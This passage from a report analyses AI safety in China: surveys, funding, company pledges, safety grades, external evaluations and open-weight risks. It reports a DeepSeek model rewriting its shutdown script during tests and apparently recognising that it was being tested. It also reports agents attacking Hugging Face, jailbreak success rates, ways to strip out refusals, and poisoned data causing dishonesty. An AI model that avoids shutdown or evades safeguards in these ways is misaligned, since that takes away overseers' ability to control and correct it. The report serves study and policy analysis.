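The comparison also depends on who was surveyed. The American polls covered adults in general, while Corvino and Li surveyed students at elite universities. In the United States, those groups can differ sharply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When a student association put the same statement to 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, only about 40% agreed. If elite students in China are also less worried than other people there, part of the apparent gap between the countries comes from comparing students with the general public.

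Fewer polls cover Chinese AI researchers. In a study published in 2023, the Center for Long-Term AI, which Zeng runs, surveyed students and scholars in AI-related fields and found that 76% thought "strong AI" was possible. The Chinese term covers both human-level AI and superintelligence. Most of them did not expect it before 2050, which may help explain a lack of urgency, but the question was about when such AI would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.

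In another Chinese survey by Zeng's centre, 27% of respondents supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and about 6% supported a pause on all large-model research. But 91% wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for every large model used in social services. Similarly, most of Corvino and Li's students favoured regulation, and relatively few wanted a pause.

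### Why optimism in surveys can mislead

The most often quoted figures measure trust in AI and provide little evidence about concern over existential risk. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index showing that more than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% in the United States. People who give that answer can still fear a catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI has a 95% chance of making life better and a 5% chance of killing everyone, which is an enormous risk, may well say that it will do more good than harm.

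Asterisk adds that optimism and fear can look the same from outside in a population that lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. A clerk who rushes to learn to use AI may be excited about it or afraid of losing her job to someone who learned first. Other polling suggests real optimism, at least about work. In a University College London survey, fewer than 10% of Chinese respondents worried that AI would reduce job openings, according to SCMP's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026).

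Political caution may also affect the answers. Corvino and Li promised anonymity, but respondents had to give their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment, and the authorities could use those IDs to identify them. The researchers thought the questions on government regulation and on cooperation with the United States were especially sensitive. On both, most students gave answers that fit official policy. For example, 61% rejected the idea that AI would develop safely without US-China cooperation.

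Some evidence suggests that the students' caution didn't distort the results much. In an online discussion of the survey, one of the researchers recalled that the students had seemed relaxed about taking part and mostly amused, though he called this "just vibes". The students' answers are better evidence. When Corvino and Li asked which AI risk concerned them most, the most common first choice was surveillance or loss of privacy, at 27%. Students who were afraid to upset the authorities would probably have picked something else. Existential risk was the second most common first choice, even though few students thought extinction from AI was a real possibility.

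The survey's age is a bigger problem. The students answered in April 2024, more than two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Xi spoke publicly about loss of control. Their answers are decent evidence of what educated young people in Beijing thought then, but poor evidence of what the Chinese public thinks now.

### Optimism and distance from the frontier

Many explanations for the limited discussion start with culture. According to The Straits Times, many people in China find warnings of an AI doomsday remote and distinctly Western. Minval Politika, an Azerbaijani outlet that summarises the same *New York Times* report, cites a Concordia AI expert who attributes this to the traditional idea that humanity and nature are one. If AI is also part of nature, people may see it as a companion rather than a monster that turns on its creator.

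Culture is a weak explanation for how much attention the risk receives, though it may affect which stories people find natural. The discussion has grown quickly in a few years, while traditional philosophy hasn't changed. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) dates the first hint of frontier safety concerns in Chinese policy discourse to September 2021, when an expert committee under the science ministry called for AI to remain under human control. In January 2026, the Party's main newspaper printed Zeng's warnings about superintelligence.

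Optimism about technology explains more. People who expect large benefits have a reason to dislike delay, which fits the students' opposition to a pause. But optimism doesn't explain why 85% of the same students wanted the government to regulate AI. They seem to have trusted the state to handle the dangers, which would reduce demand for public debate even if no one suppressed it.

China's distance from the AI frontier is a more promising explanation for the limited public discussion. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the kind of risk that worries American companies. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up so that they could "also feel the risks", according to Mint's *AI race*. This would be a poor way to learn about a danger that might be irreversible, but his comments show why the subject can seem premature.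 A Tsinghua researcher similarly told the *New York Times* that people in the industry still see AI as at an early stage and concentrate on capabilities.

If distance were the main cause, concern should rise as Chinese models improve. There is some sign of this. jacquesthibs reports that leaders of Chinese laboratories now talk openly about recursive self-improvement, though they seem to treat it mainly as a goal. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement a very plain idea. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have started to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. People who expect self-improvement to stop at about the human level have much less reason to fear it, so progress alone may not make them more concerned.

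### Money and careers

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, argued in October 2026 that the main obstacle to AI safety work in China is a lack of funding and jobs, not ideology. Its writer met talented people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time but had almost nowhere to do it. Apart from poorly funded doctoral research and a handful of jobs, graduates who care about the subject have to treat it as a hobby, whereas in San Francisco, Washington or London they could make a well-paid career of it.

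Part of the reason is that China has few independent organisations that could hire such people, and two laws from 2016 make it hard to set them up. One of them, the Charity Law, requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and its Article 4 puts charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. ChinaTalk explains that Beijing wanted private money to support health, education and poverty relief without creating an independent source of political organisation. A donor can easily pay for a school, but paying researchers to argue that national AI policy is dangerous would be much closer to what Beijing wanted to prevent.

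The Overseas NGO Law may matter even more for AI safety. It requires a foreign nonprofit to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. Many Chinese nonprofits received 80–90% of their funding from abroad before the law passed, according to the researcher Shawn Shieh, and came to rely on domestic sources for about the same share in the years after. The American foundations that fund much of the West's AI safety work therefore can't simply do the same in China.

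Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. China's smaller private fortunes explain only part of the gap. According to ChinaTalk's figures, American billionaires are about four times as rich in total as Chinese ones, but American charities receive about 27 times as much. Companies supplied 77% of Chinese donations, whereas individuals supplied 67% of American ones. This matters because an unusual cause often starts with one rich person who believes in it, while a company has to consider its relations with the government.

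China's small charity sector doesn't fully explain why independent AI safety work there has, according to ChinaTalk, "basically no money". ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give $250–600 million a year to AI safety, which is roughly 0.04–0.1% of American charitable giving if all of that money is counted as American. The same share of Chinese donations would be about $9–23 million, enough to employ a few hundred researchers, so something else must be discouraging donors. Health and education together receive 62% of Chinese donations, which fits a law that favours causes the state already approves of. Donors may also be uninterested in AI safety, or distrust charities after years of corruption scandals.

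The main alternative to private money is the state, and the largest institutions that do AI safety work in China are state bodies or have state backing. None of them works mainly on safety. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory also build models, and CAICT is a very large think tank with many other tasks. Safety researchers have to compete with this other work for money and staff. Much early Western work on existential risk involved spending years on ideas that no official considered important, which a young researcher in these hierarchical institutions would find hard to do.

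Companies pay for some safety work, mostly to satisfy regulators. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a market of vendors who promise to help companies file their products with the government. The filing standard doesn't require tests for weapons or loss of control, so vendors can succeed without knowing anything about either.

Technical research has nevertheless continued to grow, according to ChinaTalk. About one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database of Chinese frontier safety research comes from the Shanghai laboratory, and AI Frontiers names Tsinghua as another top producer. That share doesn't measure the number or quality of the papers, but their subjects are clearly relevant to catastrophic risk. Chinese researchers have recently measured the risk that AI agents will copy themselves, and studied how to make models forget harmful knowledge and resist malicious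 retraining. Researchers can publish this kind of work without publicly discussing whether AI might cause human extinction.

A lack of funding explains the shortage of professionals and independent campaigners better than it explains public opinion. American adults ranked AI last among possible causes of extinction in 2023, although their country had far more money for AI safety. Low concern could also cause low funding. Corvino and Li suggest that optimism may be one reason the Chinese state has invested so little in safety research.

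The state's priorities also help explain these limits. The Charity Law protects the Party from independent organisations, and as a side effect it reduces attention to catastrophic risk, though its drafters probably weren't thinking about AI. But no law stops the state from funding work on that risk. Planners expect China to spend trillions of yuan a year on research and development, so a few hundred posts in AI safety would cost very little by comparison. If those posts don't exist, it is largely because the officials who control the money have preferred to spend it on something else.

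### Suspicion of Western motives

According to Minval Politika's summary, the *New York Times* found that people in Chinese tech circles and the media commonly see talk of human extinction as a trick to hold back Chinese competitors, or as "fear marketing". Corvino and Li describe a related view, in which "AI doomerism" is a preoccupation of rich countries that could keep poorer ones from developing. This suspicion has some basis, since American companies would gain if their Chinese rivals slowed down, and the US government already restricts China's access to chips.

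People who ignore American warnings about AI out of suspicion don't have the same reason to ignore Zeng or Yao. Their suspicion may still make the two scientists' work harder, because a Chinese scientist who says AI could kill everyone can sound as if he is repeating a rival's argument. The proposal at Tongji to treat existential risk as a matter of China's own national security may be one way to avoid this problem.

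The suspicion also seems stronger towards proposals to slow AI development than towards warnings about its dangers. On 10 September 2026, Guangming Online carried the *Global Times* report on Anthropic's worried researchers, and the translated passage gives no sign that the newspaper doubted them. Three days later, after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace, the *Global Times* condemned the idea in an editorial as a "Cold War playbook".

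## What do Chinese AI companies do about dangerous capabilities?

Chinese developers have made some of the same promises about dangerous AI as American ones. In May 2024 Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The signatories agreed to decide in advance how much risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would keep their models below that threshold, and to stop developing or deploying a model if they couldn't. They also promised to publish a safety framework with these details before the next summit, in February 2025.

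Zhipu, now called Z.ai, missed the deadline. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, though it also called compliance elsewhere patchy. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai still had no published framework as of June 2026. At least 12 companies worldwide had such frameworks by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

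By early 2025, 17 Chinese companies had endorsed the domestic pledge, which China's AI Industry Alliance coordinates. Singer and Colville interpret its use of *anquan* differently. Companies promise to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and research frontier risks. The pledge sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, so it would be hard to break. DeepSeek signed in December 2024 but was absent from a second round of commitments in 2025.

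Neither pledge carries a penalty for breaking it. CAICT is in the best position to check compliance with the domestic pledge, since AI Safety in China describes CAICT as central to both safety testing and companies' commitments. But companies choose whether to register for its tests, and it publishes most of the results without naming the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Customers can therefore rarely learn from CAICT whether a particular signatory kept its pledge.

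American companies have promised more than Chinese ones, but they have since retreated. FLI's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This is a loss, but outsiders could see it because the original pledges were public and specific. Z.ai and DeepSeek have never published such thresholds, so outsiders could not tell if either company abandoned one.

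### What companies publish

Concordia AI found that five of China's ten leading AI companies reported safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV. The share is much lower when counted by model. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 releases by nine Chinese developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine releases had results by the day of launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

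Both counts can be right. A company that publishes one evaluation in a year presumably qualifies for Concordia's count, while SemiAnalysis would count each of the company's other releases that year as lacking one. SemiAnalysis also didn't apply a main model's results to its smaller versions, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. A developer that tested its best model and published it in ten sizes would therefore get credit for one release out of ten. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies and noted that companies could have run tests privately.

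More importantly for catastrophic risk, SemiAnalysis also found that, as of mid-September 2026, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches. But SemiAnalysis didn't give a percentage for American companies, so the 3.6% doesn't measure the gap between the countries.

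American disclosure also has gaps. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that most frontier developers don't publish safety results that outsiders can compare, according to Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag*. Of the models it tracked, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reported results on more than two of the index's responsible AI benchmarks. Even a long American safety report that describes serious work may not let readers tell whether one company's model is safer than another's.

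The countries also differ in how much their companies disclose when something goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed security incidents involving their agents, although no comprehensive federal law required it. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Colville searched Chinese developers' technical papers for incidents and found agents that exploited network access their test environments allowed, and some that crashed the company's own infrastructure. None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or attacking an outside organisation. There may have been no such incidents, but readers have to rely on the developers' own accounts.

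A company's openness can also depend on the state. Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said that all of them were already public. It later took the list down and said that future findings would go through state vulnerability databases. Giving someone time to fix a new vulnerability is a good reason to report it privately, but that reason doesn't apply to one that is already public.

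### What the FLI grades measure

In July 2026 FLI published grades for nine companies, based on evidence collected up to 3 June. A panel of seven experts, including Zeng Yi, set the grades. These are the overall grades and four of the six categories:

| Company | Home | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | B- | C+ | B- | D+ |
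| OpenAI | US | C | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | D- | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | C- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | C- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | US | F | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | D- | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, which include weak safeguards and poor privacy protection. But all three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities. This is roughly what one would expect from companies that closely follow Chinese law, which requires a lot of testing for harmful content and none for pathogens. According to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, FLI's reviewers in the previous edition credited China's binding rules on labelling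 and incident reporting with making its companies more accountable on some measures.

Between those two editions, DeepSeek's grade fell from D to F and Z.ai's from D to D-, while Alibaba's stayed at D-. FLI relies on public evidence and a survey, which Z.ai answered but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. DeepSeek therefore could get no credit for the unpublished tests it reportedly runs.

### The outside test that DeepSeek paid for

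DeepSeek has since become more open. It commissioned Concordia AI to test one of its models for the dangers that SemiAnalysis had found missing from Chinese disclosures. The results came out on 26 November 2026. According to Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings, and the fee did not depend on them. Concordia compared the model with its predecessor, the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

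DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best closed and open models in all five areas tested: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It scored above human baselines on some biology tests and could make certain laboratory problems easier to solve. Concordia considered cyberattacks and biology the main concerns.

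Its safeguards were a bigger problem. When testers adapted their attacks to get past the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs, improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points. With them on, the model was at least as safe as the comparable open models, but people who download it can run it without the guardrails.

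Concordia also gave the model chances to avoid being shut down. It rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. In tests of this kind, however, the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. It might behave better when it suspects it is being watched, or treat the situation as a puzzle and do things it wouldn't do elsewhere. Concordia advises caution in interpreting these results. It also found that the model had little ability to copy or improve itself.

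The assessment is much better evidence than a company's statement that it takes safety seriously, but it came too late to affect the launch. If "0813" stands for 13 August, the public waited more than three months for it. Concordia also worked only through DeepSeek's online interface, so it could observe the model's behavior but not its internal workings.

DeepSeek may have had foreign regulators in mind. "Systemic risk" is the European Union's legal term for dangers from the most capable general-purpose models, and earlier in 2026 the EU's AI Office invited Concordia to a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators. If Europe's rules prompted the test, it is better evidence of the value of access to the European market than of Beijing's priorities.

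### Tests across companies

Concordia also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which compares Chinese and foreign models over time. It gives each model a capability score and a safety score in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. The capability score reflects what the model could do if someone misused it or if it acted against its operators. The safety score reflects how reliably it refuses harmful requests or behaves as it should. Concordia combines the two into a Risk Index, which rises with capability and falls with safety. A model that knows a lot of virology but nearly always refuses to share it can therefore get the same index as a model that knows less but never refuses.

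*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported early results. Over a year, the highest risk index that any model had reached rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemistry. These figures cover only the riskiest models, so a typical model may have changed less. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had low indices throughout. The indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models peaked early and then fell, which suggests that Chinese developers can improve their safeguards when they work on them.

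Concordia's two updates in 2026 were less reassuring. In May it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to AI Safety in China. In August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia launched a new version of the platform in July, so the August rise may not be directly comparable with the earlier percentages.

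The split in the May results fits how companies already train their models. A developer that trains its chatbot to refuse thousands of forbidden requests can train it to refuse requests about weapons too. This method can't stop an agent from hiding its mistakes, because no user asked the agent to hide them. American developers have this problem too, so the stagnation isn't good evidence that Chinese companies in particular neglect safety.

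The Risk Index probably understates the risk of models with open weights. A good safety score lowers the index, but anyone who downloads the model can try to train the refusals out of it. The capability score is therefore a better guide to the risk from an attacker with some skill.

CAICT tested 15 coding models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. Besides the high and medium ratings already mentioned, it rated three models low risk and one "controllable". In its test of written requests, 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of more advanced attacks on their safeguards. When testers asked them to turn existing code into something malicious, they resisted 53.7% of the time. CAICT tested no American models, so its results don't show whether Chinese ones are worse.

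In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals. The American models tested for comparison complied with 8%. The US government wants American AI to win, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

DeepSeek's own technical papers include a figure showing that jailbreaks worked up to three times as often on its model as on equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. Testers at the China Media Project also got dangerous instructions from DeepSeek and Qwen chatbots within minutes, using a method people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI closed the testers' accounts after they tried a single prompt of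 this kind on its service.

These results are from 2025. Concordia found that DeepSeek's safety had improved substantially between its two most recent versions of V4 Pro, but outside testers were still finding serious weaknesses in Chinese models in 2026. Mint reported that Moonshot AI began a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to give dangerous help with violence and biological weapons. An evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 found it only a few months behind the best American models in capability but far behind in safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

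### When caution costs something

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced a two-week delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai said it would use the time to test the model and strengthen its controls. Nothing in the article indicates that a regulator ordered the delay.

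The delay was short, and many organisations take longer than two weeks to install a security update. Still, it put Z.ai at a disadvantage in a crowded market by giving rivals more time when Z.ai had one of the best open models in the world. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 roughly tied with Kimi K3, the leading open model at the time, on a widely used index of capability.

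In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had limited the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data and from the environments in which the model practises tasks, while keeping general coding skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures.

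If they are right, the restricted model failed twice as often but still succeeded four times out of five, and it did better than its predecessor. Moonshot slowed the growth of a dangerous ability without stopping it. The company says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That limit rises each time another developer produces a better hacking model, so Moonshot can then publish a more dangerous model and still meet its aim.

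Moonshot announced the limits a week after the government proposed export controls on AI that writes malware or finds vulnerabilities. It had probably decided on its limits well before the proposal, because a company has to filter training data before training on it. It may have been anticipating the controls. Other possible motives are its review of Kimi's failures and its wish to sell abroad.

*AI Safety in China* reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. This commits staff and money, but the department's title matters less than whether it can delay a launch. The department could also run content checks, which ByteDance would need staff for anyway.

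American companies have gone further in restricting what they release. Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, and FLI lists it among the systems that companies considered too dangerous to release without strong restrictions. Anthropic could limit who used Mythos because it kept the weights, while Z.ai had that control over its own model for two weeks.

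### What open weights do to safeguards

Users who download a model's weights can strip out its safety controls, retrain it for a specific task and run it without the developer's knowledge, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains of GLM-5.2. The developer can't block a suspicious user, watch for attacks or fix a weakness in copies that people already have, so finding one a month after release may help only with the next model.

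Some safeguards work better than others once a model can be downloaded. A filter on a company's website has no effect on a downloaded copy. Training a model to refuse is slightly better, but a skilled user can often undo it with a modest amount of further training. Moonshot's method of leaving dangerous material out of the training data should last longest, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. An attacker with enough time and money could still collect that material and train the model on it. Moonshot also kept the general coding skills that hacking depends on.

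Licences can help only with users who obey them. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it required any company with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign an agreement before selling the model as a cloud service (Graham and Xu, *Kimi's Tightrope*). The purpose was to earn money, but Moonshot could also use such agreements to require guardrails from large cloud companies, which would protect most ordinary users. The agreements wouldn't stop a criminal group from running its own copy without guardrails.

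Openness also has safety benefits. Researchers can study a model closely without the developer's permission, and Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody else looks at. These are decent arguments for releasing models that help defenders and only slightly help attackers. They are weaker for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because people can't be protected from a new disease as quickly as software can be patched.

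Beijing has so far accepted these risks. It allowed developers to publish DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* concludes from this that officials did not consider the danger unacceptable. They may have weighed the danger carefully, or they may have known too little about what the models could do. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, points out that without reliable tests officials will get some of these judgments wrong, and that a model wrongly approved for release would spread around the world. The Commerce Ministry did discuss export limits with large companies in July, including a possible ban on publishing their best models.

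### Shanghai's yellow and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory published its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia in July 2025, along with test results. China's leading companies lack a framework of this sort. The framework covers familiar dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as deception, self-replication, AI research without human control, and AI systems that secretly cooperate against people.

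For each danger, the laboratory defines a yellow line, which gives early warning, and a red line, which no model should cross. Developers can release a model that is below the yellow line, in the green zone, and keep monitoring it. If a model is between the two lines, they need stronger protections and should control who uses it. If it is past the red line, they should suspend development, deployment or both. The laboratory pairs this system with its "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety should improve at the same rate as capability, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other.

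The laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models in 2025 and found that none crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for their ability to persuade people, but none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks. The cyberattack result is now out of date, since a year later Z.ai considered its model's hacking ability a reason to delay publication. In later tests, the laboratory found that training data that was only 1% to 5% bad could make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects. This matters for open-weight models because an attacker can download one and retrain it on any data.

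The Shanghai framework is in some respects stricter than what American companies now promise, because it requires suspension when a model crosses a red line, whether or not competitors also stop. But the laboratory can't impose it on DeepSeek or Alibaba. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a similar problem in both countries, in which the people who know most about testing models often lack the authority to act on the results. American companies at least apply their frameworks to their own best models, though they can also rewrite those frameworks.

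### How much of the gap comes from Beijing's priorities

Chinese companies publish less about dangerous capabilities than the leading American ones, and their models have been easier to misuse. The party-state is not necessarily the cause, since some companies that don't answer to Beijing have done as badly on safety. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI and the French company Mistral as well as DeepSeek. Mistral came last, even though the EU regulates AI more strictly than the United States does.

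Money explains part of the gap. According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese developers earn little at home from text models and general assistants, and increasingly depend on customers abroad. This makes it harder for them to pay for a large safety team or a long delay. But Alibaba got the same grade as Z.ai despite being much richer, and of the two, only Z.ai answered FLI's survey and held back its model.

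The companies' distance from the frontier probably matters more, and it may also help explain the limited public debate. Both Z.ai and Moonshot acted once their models had become good at hacking. But that distance doesn't excuse the lack of published tests, because a developer can learn that its model is harmless only by testing it.

Beijing's priorities are easiest to see in the law. FLI notes that American companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, so some of their openness is a response to regulation. Chinese developers have had no such deadline. In an interview that ChinAI summarises, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that China's frontier regulation doesn't require regular attacks on models to find their weaknesses. It depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

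The Chinese government makes companies update their test questions about forbidden content every month. Z.ai and Alibaba's grades closely follow what Chinese law covers, with a C- for current harms and an F for risk assessment. Lack of money or distance from the frontier could explain low grades in general, but not why these companies do better than Meta on the harms the law covers and worse on the ones it leaves out.

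## Does the aim of political control work against attention to catastrophic risk, or for it?

Chinese companies do better on the harms that Chinese law covers than on the dangers it leaves out. This suggests that Beijing's priorities affect which risks companies work on. It doesn't show that a less controlling government would get more work on catastrophic risk, because companies under such a government might do less safety work overall.

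There are three arguments that political control reduces attention to catastrophic risk: content rules use up the available effort, officials trust that they could switch off a dangerous system, and officials would hide an accident. There are also two arguments that it increases attention: the Party has reason to fear an AI that nobody controls, and it has the power to stop one quickly.

### Do content rules use up the effort?

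This argument has three premises:

1. A political error can end a company's business.
2. Companies and regulators therefore put their effort into political content.
3. Without that pressure, some of the effort would go to catastrophic risk.

The first premise is plausible, though somewhat exaggerated. A company can't launch a public chatbot without filing it, and regulators can suspend one that breaks the rules. But no major Chinese AI developer seems to have gone out of business because of its chatbot's political answers. Companies fear penalties like the one in April 2018, when regulators made ByteDance close Neihan Duanzi, a popular joke-sharing app, over vulgar content. ByteDance's founder apologised and promised to expand its team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The company still prospered, but it had lost a product and moved a lot of money into checking content.

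There is good evidence for the second premise. China Media Project describes sample test questions written partly by a body that helped draft the filing standard. The questions test whether a chatbot will say that advocating human rights can threaten state power, and that academic research or public art can count as "terrorism and extremism". The people who write and grade such questions need to know the Party's line very well. Few of them could test a model's knowledge of virology, so content checks compete with weapons tests mainly for money and managers' time.

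The third premise is the weakest. xAI and Mistral got failing grades from the Future of Life Institute even though they don't have to satisfy Chinese censors. Z.ai does have to satisfy them, yet its co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July 2026 that it would invest in "extreme safety governance". According to Mint (2026), this includes billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions. Tang may not keep the promise, and the research could also improve Z.ai's products, but he evidently thought that content rules left room for other safety work.

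Defenders of China's system reply that regulators can use the same filing and inspection powers to address other risks. There are signs that they have started. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to CNA. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the world's first of its kind.

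But a regulator needs more than legal power. Writing about talks between China and the United States, Asia Society argues that agencies must be able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action on the results. Without these abilities, it says, a leader's endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". The point applies equally to domestic rules. An inspector who can order any test still has to know which one would reveal that a model can help make a pathogen.

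The argument therefore explains what Chinese companies test for better than it explains how much they care about catastrophe.

### Could the state switch a dangerous AI off?

Some observers think Chinese officials are relaxed about runaway AI because they expect to be able to shut it down. Lily Kuo, for example, pictures Beijing cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. This belief would reduce attention to the risk only if officials hold it and prepare less because of it.

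The evidence that policymakers hold this belief is indirect. CNA reports that they generally treat AI as "powerful but governable". That could mean they trust an off switch, or equally that they rely on tests and standards that make one unnecessary. According to MIRI, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". He apparently didn't take this ability for granted, since he said governments had to ensure it. The TC260 specialists who described a scenario in which an AI copies itself and gathers resources can't have taken it for granted either.

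If some officials do hold the belief, they are partly right. To switch off an AI system, the state has to notice the danger, find every copy, reach the machines that run them, and accept the consequences of stopping them. It could do all of this quickly for a chatbot that runs only on Alibaba's servers.

Beijing couldn't shut down every copy of a model with open weights. It could order DeepSeek to delete a dangerous model, but a copy on a server in Germany would keep running. Roughly 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face are built on Chinese base models, according to Trivium China Podcast. Beijing also can't shut down foreign models, and it couldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents when they attacked Hugging Face. China's controls on cross-border internet traffic might block some foreign attacks, but they wouldn't stop an AI that was already running on Chinese machines.

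Cutting off the internet would also be very expensive. More than a billion people use the WeChat app to talk, pay for goods and run businesses, as Thorbecke notes. The AI+ initiative should make a shutdown more damaging, because a hospital or power company that depends on AI agents can't easily do without them for a week. Officials might also have little time to decide whether to order one. In September 2026 researchers at Calif, a Californian security company, showed how a bug they could create with AI tools would take full control of a WeChat account in seconds.

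Beijing seems to know that open weights weaken its control. When the Commerce Ministry discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July 2026, it was trying to balance competitive models, security risk and "controllability", according to an earlier episode of the Trivium China Podcast. Officials would have had less reason to hold those talks if they were sure they could switch off anything.

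The Chinese government may be complacent because it believes it can shut AI down, but this is a poor general explanation for low attention to catastrophic risk, because the official record contains more worry about losing that ability than confidence in having it.

### Would officials hide an accident?

The argument about secrecy rests on officials' career incentives. If superiors punish officials for reporting bad news, an official who learns of an AI accident has a reason to conceal it. The superiors then believe that AI is safer than it is and give the danger less attention.

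COVID-19 is the usual example of political control working against attention to risk. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about an illness resembling SARS. The head of the government's expert team did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. According to a podcast summary, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to open-weight AI, and that its conduct during COVID-19 suggests it would close itself off rather than share what happened.

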